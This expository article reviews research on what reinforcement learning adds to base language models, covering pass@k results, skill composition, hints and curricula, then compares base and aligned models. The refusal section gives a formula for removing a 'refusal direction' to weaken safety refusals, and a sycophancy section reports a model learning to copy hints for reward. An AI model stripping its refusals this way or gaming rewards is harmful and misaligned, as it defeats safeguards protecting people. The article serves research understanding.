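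The 1% threshold depends on what the examples contain. In a related experiment, school problems again made up only 0.1% of the pretraining data, but they covered all levels of difficulty. The skills transferred even when reinforcement learning used only zoo problems. In another experiment, simple school problems made up 1% of the pretraining data, and the skills transferred little until school problems made up about 10% of the reinforcement learning data. At that point, pass@128 on school problems rose by more than 76 points.

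These results support the view that reinforcement learning needs something to build on, but not the stronger claim that it only repeats what the base model already learned. In the main experiment, the base models had seen no long school problems, and Zhang and colleagues report that correct solutions to the harder ones often had structures unlike those of the zoo problems.

### Mid-training before reinforcement learning

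A developer with harder problems can use them for reinforcement learning or give the model worked solutions to them in mid-training. To compare the two fairly, Zhang and colleagues converted the cost of reinforcement learning into an equivalent number of ordinary training tokens. For a model with P parameters, ordinary training takes about 6P calculations per token. Reinforcement learning takes 10P: 2P to write the token, 2P to run the reference model for the KL penalty, and 6P to update the weights. This gives

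equivalent tokens = (10/6) × problems × attempts per problem × tokens per attempt

Running 100 training steps with 1,024 problems per step, six attempts per problem and 2,048 tokens per attempt takes as much compute as mid-training on 2.1 billion tokens.

Mid-training and reinforcement learning both used mostly problems with 11 to 14 operations. Spending 80% of the compute on mid-training and 20% on reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on those problems. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, spending 80% on reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1, and combining the stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%. But with the equivalent of 8.4 billion tokens or more, reinforcement learning alone reached the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems. Mid-training therefore seems to have reduced the compute needed to solve those problems, by giving reinforcement learning more successes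 to reinforce, without being strictly necessary.

When Zhang and colleagues rewarded correct steps as well as correct answers, pass@1 on the harder problems rose by another 4% to 5%, and models made fewer structural errors in their solutions.

### Converging on one format

*Echo Chamber* examines familiar problems more closely. Zhao and colleagues pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on openly available mathematical text and collections of worked solutions with recognisable formats. TinyGSM contains 12.3 million problems with solutions in Python. OpenMathInstruct1 also uses code, but in a different style, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary language. A model pretrained on a mixture of these wrote answers in all three formats.

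The main experiments applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K using PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO. Within one pass through the problems, a 150-million-parameter model had switched to writing almost nothing but TinyGSM-style code, and its accuracy rose most sharply during the same period. Majority-vote accuracy over 64 answers improved by about 5%, while pass@64 fell slightly by the end. With a KL penalty ten times as strong, the model still wrote some answers in ordinary language, pass@1 ended up about the same, and pass@64 held steady.

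Reinforcement learning usually settled on the format that was most accurate to begin with, but not always. In one model, 62% of the initial answers followed OpenMathInstruct1 and 28% followed TinyGSM, yet training settled on TinyGSM. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the initial proportions hardly changed, but training settled on OpenMathInstruct1, even though TinyGSM answers had been more accurate at the start. The model's overall accuracy dropped.

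This is a very clear case of amplification because the researchers knew where each format came from. But reinforcement learning did more than amplify a format, since models pretrained on TinyGSM alone also improved, and they had no other format to drop. After training on GSM8K, 1-billion-parameter models also did better on the harder MATH-500 problems, in one case rising from 33.4% to 43.8%. On recent AIME problems, pass@1 hardly moved but pass@64 went up, the reverse of the usual narrowing. The pretraining solutions had covered problems derived from GSM8K and MATH, so the study mostly covers familiar kinds of problems, on which Zhang and colleagues also found little gain at large k.

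### Learning f(g(x)) from f and g

Outside that region, researchers have focused on whether a model can learn to combine skills it already has. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. For example, if func_15 reverses a string and func_16 doubles its first letter, func_16(func_15("cat")) turns "cat" into "tac" and then "ttac". The pretraining data for the starting model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, isn't public, but it can't have included the meanings given to these names.

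In the first stage of training, the prompts defined a function and the model wrote out how to apply it. The researchers kept the correct solutions, deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the result, so that it had to remember what each function did. In the second stage, the prompts gave only the functions' names. One copy of the model trained on single functions and another on pairs, both using GRPO with a reward for the right output. A third copy trained on the same pairs using rejection fine-tuning, which repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions. The test problems used functions that the second stage had left out.

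| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | 2.6% at most |

Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions raised accuracy on chains of four from 1% to 15%. The skill also carried over to Countdown, where a model that had learned the basic steps but had practised combining only string functions reached 35% on three-step problems.

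The model in the first row got about 90% of single functions right. If only its accuracy per step mattered, it should have solved about 81% of the pairs and 73% of the chains of three, but it did far worse. Yuan and colleagues examined the errors and found that untrained models often skipped part of a chain or connected the functions wrongly. After training on pairs, these mistakes dropped sharply and most of the remaining errors came from individual functions. So the model had lacked something besides reliability on single functions, unlike the models in the last section that improved on invented arithmetic after practising single operations.

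It is harder to say whether combining functions was new to Llama. Its pretraining data surely included nested functions in code, and the first stage of training then taught it to call only a single function. Reinforcement learning may have partly restored a tendency that this first stage had suppressed. The starting accuracy of 5% on chains of three also shows that the model could sometimes combine functions, though Yuan and colleagues report that its pass@k on the hardest problems was near zero until training raised it.

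Other results disagree on whether practice on composed problems is necessary. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate maths skills, often to above 69% accuracy, and found that they rarely solved problems that needed two of the skills together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that practice on composed tasks improved the single skills too, but practice on single skills didn't teach composition. A study of programming found the opposite.

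### Puzzles the model always fails

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for problems that a model couldn't solve at all. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a small programming language for the factories and explained it in the prompt. In one family of puzzles, called HAS, the factory must accept exactly the tapes that contain a given colour pattern, such as green-green-red-blue-blue.

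Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each, so its average success rate is below about one in 4,300 with 95% confidence. Ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only factories that passed every test, made no progress.

Sun and colleagues next gave partial credit, so a factory that sorted 60% of the test tapes correctly earned 0.6. This reward rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, with fewer than one attempt in 10,000 fully correct. They then continued training this model with the all-or-nothing reward again. For about 450 steps it solved less than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose sharply, and the final model solved essentially all of the test puzzles.

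The long wait makes sense because successes were so rare. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts each, or 768 attempts. At one success in 10,000 attempts, the model would produce a complete solution only about once every 13 steps, so it could learn, but very slowly. Storing successful attempts and reusing them made the jump happen earlier.

Practice on easier puzzles could replace the partial credit, depending on the puzzles. After some basic puzzles, practice on matching more general colour patterns led to near-complete mastery of HAS, but practice on an equally difficult family that treated the colours as binary digits did not. On a harder family called PREPEND, the rate of full solutions stayed at zero even with partial credit.

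This experiment is some of the best evidence that reinforcement learning can take a model from consistent failure to mastery without anyone showing it a solution. It is weaker evidence that the model came up with a new idea, because computer science textbooks explain how to build a machine that spots a pattern. The model may have known the principle and lacked a way to apply it with the game's parts. It had already been through post-training, so the experiment provides little evidence about true base models.

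The same study tested composition with programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on six separate features, including moving walls and gravity, the model handled several unseen combinations 60% to 70% of the time, up from almost never. This conflicts with the results of Yuan and colleagues and *OMEGA*. Sun and colleagues suggest that code is easier to combine because a program can contain both modules, while a maths problem may need a new line of reasoning to connect two skills. The trained model still scored near zero on tests that required an entirely different approach, such as recognising starting conditions that make a ball repeat its path perfectly.

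### What gets training started from zero

In these studies, as the theory predicts, a model learns nothing from an all-or-nothing reward while every attempt fails. Training that began with no detectable successes worked only when the researchers added other help. Sun and colleagues used partial credit or related puzzles, and Zhang and colleagues used problems a little shorter than the ones they wanted the model to solve.

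Studies disagree more sharply about how much the model must know about combining skills before reinforcement learning. In *Select and Improve* (2026), each problem chained several calculations in a finite field, a number system with a limited set of values. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five calculations worked well if the earlier fine-tuning data had included some chains of two. Without those, it had no effect, even though the model could do each calculation separately. The paper describes its findings as in tension with those of Yuan and colleagues.

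The results may differ because training started with chains of different lengths. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, which their model could sometimes solve already. *Select and Improve* started with chains of at least three parts, which a model that had never seen a chain would have solved far less often. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) fits this explanation. On chains of four string functions, accuracy stayed below 3% with reinforcement learning alone. A supervised warm-up on composed problems raised accuracy to 40–48%, depending on the functions, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 50–61%.

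Supervised training on compositions evidently works in that case, yet rejection fine-tuning failed in the string experiments of Yuan and colleagues. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) found an intermediate result. They pretrained a model on known chains of symbol replacements and rewarded only correct final answers. Rejection fine-tuning helped at first and then levelled off, while reinforcement learning went on to solve problems that the pretrained model rarely solved, even with many more samples. Since the pretrained model did occasionally solve them, there was probably something to reinforce.

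The evidence shows that a model can learn to solve problems far beyond what it could previously solve with any realistic number of samples, if training leads up to them through easier problems or partly correct work. The people who design that training contribute information, but much less than a worked solution would. These experiments don't show that a right-or-wrong reward can create an ability from nothing.

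### From tiny models to large ones

The need for some early success should apply to models of any size, but the numerical results may not. In *Echo Chamber*, model size affected which behaviour reinforcement learning amplified. The 150-million-parameter model converged on TinyGSM code, but a 1-billion-parameter model with the same pretraining data converged on ordinary language, although this was its least common format at first and was less accurate than TinyGSM.

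The 1% threshold for school stories is even harder to apply to larger models. If the percentages refer to tokens, 1% of that pretraining data is 100 million tokens. If the proportion is what matters, a model pretrained on 10 trillion tokens would need 100 billion, more than most specialist subjects could supply. The requirement would be a modest 100 million tokens if the absolute amount matters instead. The experiment used only one size of model and dataset, so its results can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

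Real subjects are also more varied than generated arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues say their results reconcile the two sides of the debate, because Yue and colleagues tested maths and code that pretraining had already covered. But this doesn't fully explain the earlier results. In Yue and colleagues' training run, many problems were at the edge of the base model's competence and a third were still unsolved after 256 attempts, yet pass@256 fell.

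A likely reason is that a 15-operation word problem needs the same additions and multiplications as a 12-operation one, only more of them. Two competition problems may share very little, so practice on one doesn't necessarily help with the other. If this is the reason, experiments with generated problems overstate how much reinforcement learning would extend a model's abilities in ordinary mathematics, and are a better guide to its effect on long tasks that repeat the same few operations.

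*Composition-RL* (2026) trained larger models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on pairs of existing problems joined so that the answer to the first became an input to the second. On chains of three problems, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and the largest model scored 78.4%, compared with 58.5%. Practice on pairs helped with longer chains, as Yuan and colleagues also found. But the comparison models were already solving 40% to 70% of these problems, so the results show a gain in reliability and don't test whether the training works when a model initially solves none of the problems.

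## Longer, guided and large-scale reinforcement learning

Most of the evidence that RLVR adds little at large k comes from short training runs. Yue and colleagues trained for 450 steps on 2,000 problems, and left open whether much more training could make a model surpass its base model.

A short run of reinforcement learning may do little more than elicit abilities the base model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose its most probable token, but got right after brief reinforcement learning. With random sampling, the base model solved 23.5% of them on a single attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts. The paper suggests that longer training can also bring modest gains in reasoning if the model has room to improve.

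### Thousands of steps instead of hundreds

ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 Nvidia project, is the best-known test of longer training. Its second version trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 3,000 steps on maths, code, science, instruction following and Reasoning Gym, a collection of computer-generated puzzles.

Long runs tend to stall because the model's attempts become too similar to learn from. ProRL skips problems on which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and lets a token's probability rise further in one update than it can fall. It also applies a KL penalty, but regularly replaces the reference model with a recent copy, so the penalty doesn't permanently keep the model close to its starting point. When Yue and colleagues added a small, ordinary KL penalty, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 fell a lot.

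ProRL's developers concluded that long training extends what a model can solve. Some of them later helped Wu and colleagues check this with far more sampling. ProRL's first version gained 36 questions and lost 163. The second version, whose results are described under the support theorem, gained 48 and lost 175, or 12 more of each.

Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside maths. Gains made up 3.6% of the model's successes outside maths, compared with 0.7% in maths. This fits the idea that RLVR adds more where pretraining supplied less practice.

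Wu and colleagues focused on puzzle types that ProRL's developers had described as hard for the starting model, and allowed up to 16,384 attempts at each puzzle. On nine types, the starting model caught up completely. In a hard graph-colouring task, for example, it solved 12% of the puzzles at the first attempt and ProRL solved 96%, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. ProRL kept its lead on three types: colouring 20-point graphs, Boxnet, and a one-dimensional version of the ARC pattern puzzles. On three others, which involved counting legs, family relationships and power functions, the starting model overtook ProRL. The starting model also did better on AIME 2024, where it solved 28 of the 30 problems within 8,192 attempts and ProRL's first version solved 25.

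These gains and losses don't seem to be only sampling luck. Wu and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to solutions written by Claude Sonnet 4, using perplexity (lower means more probable). Training lowered the perplexity from 1.65 to 1.38 on olympiad problems that only ProRL had solved, and raised it from 1.70 to 2.12 on AIME 2024 problems that only the starting model had solved.

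ProRL's reinforcement learning used no hints or outside solutions, so its gains came from reward, helped by the choice of tasks. But the starting model was already a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, not a true base model.

### Hundreds of attempts per problem

ProRL's scores stopped improving after about 3,000 steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training from that point in two ways, with the usual 16 attempts per problem and with 512.

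| Further training | Hours | Maths | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 16 attempts per problem | 134 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| 512 attempts per problem | 123 | 62.9 | 53.5 | 62.8 |
| 512 attempts per problem | 174 | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

Their explanation also suggests why RLVR narrows a model's range. They simplify the problem to choosing a single token, where several tokens may be correct. An update raises the probability of the correct tokens that the model sampled and lowers the probability of the wrong ones it sampled. Neither change can reduce the total probability of the correct tokens, but the update also changes the probabilities of tokens that the model didn't sample, which can reduce the total. For instance, if most of the sampled tokens were correct, a correct token that the model didn't sample loses probability.

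The expected contribution of a token with probability p to this third effect is proportional to

p² × (1 − p)^N

where N is the number of attempts. For a correct token with a probability of 1%, the factor (1 − p)^N is 0.85 with 16 attempts and 0.006 with 512. With 512 attempts, the model almost always samples that token at least once, so training rewards it instead of squeezing it out. In a simulation with 10,000 correct tokens out of 128,000, a large enough N stopped any correct token from losing probability.

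Whole solutions are much harder to cover than single tokens because there are vastly more possible solutions. Even large groups of attempts usually miss very rare successes. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 512 attempts contains a success about 5% of the time, compared with 0.16% for a group of 16. On some tests neither method produced consistent gains, and Liu and colleagues suggest that even 512 attempts may be too few for the harder problems.

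They argue that the earlier plateau came from too little exploration and isn't a fundamental limit of RLVR. The scores support the claim about exploration, although the gains are small. In an equal-compute comparison covering over 10,000 results on individual problems, pass@1 was higher by an average of a third of a percentage point. A gain in pass@1 can't show that the model solves problems that were previously out of its reach.

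### Half a million problems

Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, used a wider range of problems and model sizes. They trained five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on a collection of 514,234 problems, of which 450,000 were maths and the rest code and science. The runs were fairly short. Each had 256 steps of 1,024 problems, which covers about 262,000 problems, or half of the collection. Before reinforcement learning, one round of SFT taught the models the answer format.

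The researchers looked at test problems that a model, always choosing its most probable token, got wrong before training and right afterwards. They counted a problem as self-distillation if at least one of 16 random attempts had succeeded before training, and as a capability gain if all 16 had failed.

Every model gained some capability, but most of the progress at every size came from self-distillation. Each model learned to solve about a quarter of the problems it had initially failed. The smallest model had failed 3,195 problems and the largest 1,532, so larger models had less to gain from the same tests.

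Nath and colleagues describe the capability gains as problems that a model couldn't solve "even at high k", but they allowed only 16 attempts. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail 16 attempts in a row 44% of the time. Many of these problems would probably have counted as solvable with the 1,024 attempts that Yue and colleagues allowed. The test also misses some gains, because it gives the trained model only one attempt at problems that may have gone from impossible to occasionally solvable. But the main finding is robust, because a larger k could only move more problems from capability gain to self-distillation.

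### Hints when every attempt fails

A group of attempts that all fail gives GRPO nothing to learn from. The same team designed a method called Guide for these cases:

1. The model makes eight attempts at a problem without help.
2. If all eight fail, it makes eight more with a hint in the prompt.
3. Training makes the successful hinted solutions more probable as answers to the original prompt, without the hint.

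The last step needs a correction because the model wrote the solution under a different prompt from the one it is learning to answer. Guide weights each token by

weight = P(token | problem) / P(token | problem and hint)

The numerator is the token's probability under the model being trained, and the denominator is its probability under the copy that wrote the solution. Suppose a hint raises the probability of a crucial token from 0.01 to 0.5. The weight is then only 0.02, so the model would learn least from the tokens whose probability the hint raised most. Nath and colleagues add an adjustment that gives such tokens relatively more influence. They also removed GRPO's usual limit on these ratios, because training with the limit broke down after about 50 steps.

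GPT-4o wrote the hints from human solutions, under instructions to guide the model without giving key steps away. In one example, a right-angled triangle has legs of 3 and 4. Each corner is moved in turn along a line parallel to the opposite side, until the triangle is again right-angled and has one leg of 1. Without help, the model treated the new triangle as having the same shape as the old one and answered 4/5. The hint was that such moves leave the area unchanged, which is the idea the problem depends on, though not the answer itself. The area is 6, so the other leg must be 12, which the model then worked out.

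The table shows average scores on seven maths tests for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with no hints at test time.

| Training | One attempt | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 58.1% |
| SFT on human solutions | 40.4% | 53.8% |
| GRPO | 49.3% | 67.1% |
| Guide | 51.0% | 70.2% |

Most of the improvement therefore came from reward alone, and the hints added 1.7 points with one attempt and 3.1 with 16. The largest difference was on AIME 2025, where the base model solved 4 of the 30 problems within 16 attempts, the GRPO model 9 and the Guide model 14. When the researchers gave hints for every problem, the average score with one attempt was only 41.0%, probably because the model had too little practice working without them.

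The poor result for SFT is surprising, since human solutions contain more information than hints. Wu and colleagues found the opposite with the same base model but different problems and solutions, so whether SFT widens a model's range evidently depends on the demonstrations. With 256 attempts, SFT matched or improved on the base model's coverage on all six of their tests, while RLVR training on the same problems reduced it on four. On Minerva, RLVR led SFT by 40.8% to 36.0% with one attempt, but SFT led by 66.9% to 55.2% with 256.

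Hints don't have to come from a stronger model. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to split problems into sub-questions. This model earned a reward if a solver that saw the sub-questions reached the right answer at least once in several attempts. The researchers then used the sub-questions as hints to train a second model, and report better results on maths tests than competing methods. Adding sub-questions to a prompt raised pass@k even without further training. They conclude that the model already had the necessary knowledge but had trouble combining it. The only outside information is the answer key, so this counts as learning from reward, with a more useful way of exploring.

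### Temporary examples

In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) gave the model solved examples and gradually took them away. Half of the prompts included two similar solved problems at the start of training, and none did by the end.

One test used Q, a programming language for financial applications that rarely appears in public code. Before reinforcement learning, a Qwen model with additional pretraining on Q solved none of the 136 programming problems without examples in its prompt, and 0.4% with them. GRPO alone raised its score to 5.0%, and GRPO with temporary examples raised it to 26.3%.

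Ordinary GRPO had mostly taught the model to write valid code. 89% of its programs were valid, but they rarely passed all the tests, even though the reward gave partial credit for each test passed. The extra 21 points depended on a bank of 50 working Q programs, so they didn't come from reward alone. But those programs may not have taught the model anything it lacked. Its pretraining had already included Q code. Also, only 3% of its answers before training were valid Q, so its initial score of zero could reflect an inability to answer in the right form.

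The benefits also varied by task. With another reinforcement learning algorithm, temporary examples raised a small Qwen model's score on sorting words from 20% to 67% but lowered its score on manipulating grids of numbers from 9% to 2%.

### A curriculum that claims to move the boundary

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (June 2026) claimed to have extended what models can solve at large k. They first gave a model 256 attempts at each of about 1,950 training problems and sorted the problems by how many attempts the first success took. A teacher model then wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 problems that the model had solved rarely or not at all. They trained the model on those solutions with SFT, then with GRPO on problems from a chosen range of difficulty. They ran this cycle three times.

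Across five starting models and three maths tests, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, whereas plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Four of the five models had already been post-trained. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, whose score rose from 40.0% to 52.2% on AIME 2024 and from 26.7% to 45.6% on AIME 2025.

A base model can solve more problems when given more than 256 attempts. In the experiments of Yue and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems within 1,024 attempts. The curriculum model's 52.2% is about 16 problems. Different sampling settings could explain part of the difference, but the base model may well have solved the curriculum model's new problems with more attempts.

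Some of the figures also need checking. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the pass@256 scores imply that the starting model left 53 test problems unsolved, but the paper counts 86. It also gives two first-attempt scores for the trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, 63.9% and 46.1%. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 starts at 0% on AIME 2024 and reaches only 16.7% with 256 attempts, which is implausibly low. If a length limit cut off its long solutions, training could have raised its score just by teaching it to finish sooner.

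The experiments can't show whether the improvement came from the reward, the problem selection, the teacher's solutions or some combination of them. Cai and colleagues compare each starting model with plain RLVR and with the full curriculum, but they don't test a version with only the selected problems or only the teacher's solutions.

Each model received only 60 to 103 solutions from the teacher over the three rounds. The cycle's designers present this small number as an advantage, but it also makes it less likely that the teacher supplied mathematics the model lacked. The teacher's instructions called for self-checking and several approaches to each problem, and a few dozen demonstrations might be enough to bring out those habits in a model that already had them.

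### The largest systems

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1-Zero, an early demonstration of RLVR on a very large base model. DeepSeek trained it from the 671-billion-parameter V3 base model without prior SFT. The company reported that reinforcement learning raised the model's average single-attempt score on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 71.0%.

This is a large gain in reliability, but the two averages fit very different explanations. If the base model solved each problem in 15.6% of attempts, it would solve 93% of them within 16 attempts, and training may only have made those successes more frequent. If it always solved a few problems and never solved the rest, training must have added a great deal. The AIME 2024 problems were also public months before DeepSeek released the base model, so its pretraining data could have included them.

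An open mathematical problem seems to be a better test because a model is unlikely to have memorised a solution, although problems listed as open occasionally turn out to have been solved in a forgotten paper. But a proof that is new to mathematics isn't necessarily beyond the base model, which can also combine familiar steps in an order that nobody has published. To find out whether post-training made the difference, researchers would have to sample the base model on the same problem under the same conditions.

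Outsiders can't compare the strongest commercial systems with their base models because the companies don't publish those base models. Comparing one release with the next doesn't help much either, since the developer may have changed the pretraining data, model size, post-training and tools all at once.

Computing power used at answer time makes it harder to tell whether training gave a model a new ability. Suppose a system makes 10,000 attempts at a proof and a formal proof checker picks out the one that works. The system has solved the problem, but the model inside it might succeed only once in 10,000 attempts, and its base model might do the same. The announcement of a single proof is effectively a pass@k result in which k, the number of attempts, is unknown.

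### Information from tools

Tools are another source of novelty. An agent is a system in which a language model can take actions such as searching the web or running a program, so it can report facts that were never in the model's weights. Llama 3 8B's pretraining ended too early to include the most streamed song of 2023, but with a search engine the model could find and repeat the answer. Raghavendra and colleagues did much the same by hand when they put news events in a base model's prompt.

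Programs can supply new information too. A model checking a possible pattern in the prime numbers can write code to test the first million cases, then build on a result it could not have worked out token by token. If the agent's final answer is new, the novelty may come mostly from the search results or the calculation rather than from post-training.

Post-training still matters here, because the model has to decide when to search, write useful queries and detect wrong results. A fair comparison would give the base model the same tools, with a prompt that explains how to use them. Any remaining difference would show what post-training added to the model's use of tools. Removing the tools from both models would show how much of the post-trained model's knowledge is in its weights.

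Training with tools makes it harder to separate what a model learns from rewards from what it learns from outside text. Suppose a model looks up a fact during reinforcement learning, repeats it in its answer and earns a reward. Training then makes that text more probable, so some of the fact may end up in the weights. The reward is only a 0 or a 1, but the search result can contain whole pages of outside text, so the limits on how much a model can learn from rewards alone don't apply to an agent that can look things up while it trains.

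## Behaviours and internal mechanisms before and after alignment

Repeated sampling is a poor way to compare the behaviours of base and aligned models, because a base model will occasionally write almost any kind of reply. A useful comparison must measure how often a behaviour appears and whether it appears at the right times. A model that refuses half of all requests at random, for example, is not safe, because it still answers about half of the harmful ones.

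### Refusing harmful requests

Base models can refuse. The base Llama 2 7B became about as safe as its chat version when Lin and colleagues put eight example dialogues in its prompt, and also when Chen, Perin and colleagues retrained only its output layer. Base models also have some ability to refuse selectively, since Olmo's base model distinguished safe requests from unsafe ones much better after the right opening words.

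Researchers can also look for refusal inside the network. While a model processes text, its internal state at each token is a list of thousands of numbers. Subtracting the average state on harmless requests from the average state on harmful ones gives a "refusal direction". To weaken refusal, researchers remove this direction from every internal state h:

h′ = h − (h · r) r

where r is the refusal direction scaled to length one, and h · r measures how far h points that way.

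Alignment seems to change how a model represents refusal but keep the base model's way of representing truth. Comparisons of base and post-trained models from several families have found that a "truthfulness direction", which separates true statements from false ones, is nearly the same in both models and works when transferred between them. The refusal direction differs between the two and transfers poorly.

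This doesn't make refusal a new ability. A base model answers most harmful requests, so few refusals go into the average used to find its refusal direction. That direction may mostly mark dangerous topics. The aligned model's direction comes from requests it refuses, and the two directions could differ for that reason alone.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. A base model will surely do this some of the time, since people in forums often agree with each other's mistakes. The question is how alignment training strengthens or weakens this tendency.

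It can become much stronger even when the reward has nothing to do with agreement. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic with GRPO. Each prompt included a hint, such as "Another person suggested D." The model earned a reward only for the correct answer. The share of hints that were right varied across runs, from 10% to 90%.

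To measure how much the model relied on hints, they gave it 512 questions, each with two different wrong hints. If B and C are both wrong answers, then

reliance on hints = P(model chooses B | hint says B) − P(model chooses B | hint says C)

A model that ignores hints scores zero, even if it often chooses B by mistake. After 100 updates, models whose training hints were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the test.

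The likely reason is that copying the hint increased the model's reward. If the hint is right 75% of the time, a model that always copies it gets the reward 75% of the time without doing any arithmetic. This model has only 0.5 billion parameters and may well have answered fewer than 75% of the questions correctly on its own. A model that already got 95% right would lose reward by copying, so the same training might make it less sycophantic.

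This may also not be sycophancy in the usual sense, because relying on a source that is usually right is sensible, and the test then used only wrong hints. The model had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment can't show how a base model compares with its first aligned version. It shows that training can greatly change how often a behaviour appears without anyone choosing to reward that behaviour.

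### Checking and correcting its own work

Reasoning models often write "wait" partway through a solution and go back over a step. Base models also do this to some extent, before any reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) took OLMo-2 models from various points in pretraining and tested them on problems with planted errors. Even partly pretrained models corrected some of the errors, and they pointed out mistakes more often as pretraining went on.

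Pointing out a mistake and fixing it are separate skills. On one programming task, the models started to comment on errors before they could reliably correct them. The paper hypothesizes that a base model may need to reach some threshold of reflection before post-training can turn it into a good reasoner.

Doubting answers more often doesn't by itself make a model more accurate. Suppose a model's first answer is right 60% of the time. It then doubts half of its answers at random, changes every right answer it doubts to a wrong one, and corrects half of the wrong answers it doubts. It loses 30 points and gains 10, so its accuracy falls to 40%. If it doubted only 5% of its right answers but still half of its wrong ones, it would lose 3 points and gain 10, ending at 67%. The benefit depends on whether the model doubts wrong answers more often than right ones, which a count of how often it writes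 "wait" doesn't measure.

Imitating reflective text doesn't seem to teach models to tell their correct answers from their incorrect ones. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) cites an earlier finding that reasoning models trained by SFT never learned to do this. Their answers after reflecting mostly repeated the ones before. SFT on text full of reflection still raised accuracy, but by improving the first answer. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 behaved in much the same way when Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues tested it on medical codes, writing "wait" and then keeping its first idea.

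There is therefore quite good evidence that pretraining alone produces some real correction. If post-training adds something, it is more likely to improve a model's judgement about when to reconsider than to create the habit of reconsidering.

### Detecting an injected thought

A stronger candidate for a behaviour that post-training creates is reporting on internal states. Asking a model how it feels is no use as a test, because it has read countless descriptions of feelings and can imitate them. Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the researchers know the right answer because they changed the internal state themselves:

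1. The researchers record the model's internal state while it reads text in capital letters, say, and subtract its state on a control text. This gives a vector for "all caps".
2. They tell the model that they may inject a thought into its activations (its internal states), and ask whether it notices one.
3. In some trials they add the vector to the model's internal state, and in others they add nothing.

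Claude models sometimes reported an injected thought and named it correctly. In the "all caps" example, the model reported the thought immediately, before it had written anything about capital letters, so it couldn't have noticed the injection by reading its own answer. The detection must have happened inside the network. The rest of its description, including the remark that the thought was "overly intense", may have been made up.

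*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also ran the test on base models, mainly with Google's Gemma3-27B and a set of 500 concepts such as "bread" and "justice". The base model received the conversation as a plain transcript labelled "User:" and "Assistant:". A language model judged whether each answer claimed to detect something. The researchers multiplied the vector by the strength shown in the table before adding it.

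| Gemma3-27B | Strength | Claims detection after an injection | Claims detection with no injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | up to 4 | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% |
| Post-trained | 2 | 10.8% | 0% |
| Post-trained, refusal direction removed | 2 | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The base model claimed to detect an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not one had been injected. Its answers were coherent and addressed the question, but they were unrelated to its internal state. If half the trials contain an injection, the probability of one is still about 50% after the base model says "yes".

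At a strength of 4, the post-trained model detected 66.1% of the concepts in an easier group and 8.8% in a harder one, or about 37% overall, slightly below the base model's rate. Post-training did not make the model report more injections, but it eliminated the false alarms, so a "yes" was now evidence of an injection.

The transcript format doesn't explain the base model's failure. The post-trained model could still do the task, though somewhat worse, when the researchers left out the usual chat formatting or all the role labels, and it still gave no false alarms. But when they rewrote the conversation as a story, or as a dialogue between a researcher, Alice, and an AI, Bob, it began to report injected thoughts when there were none. A base model may treat every such conversation as fiction, in which an AI that detects an injected thought fits the story at least as well as one that doesn't.

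### Which training produces the ability?

OLMo-3.1-32B is useful here because its developers published a copy from each stage of training. The base model gave many false alarms, and so did the version after SFT. The ability first appeared after direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, DPO minimises

−log σ( β [ log(π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋)) ] )

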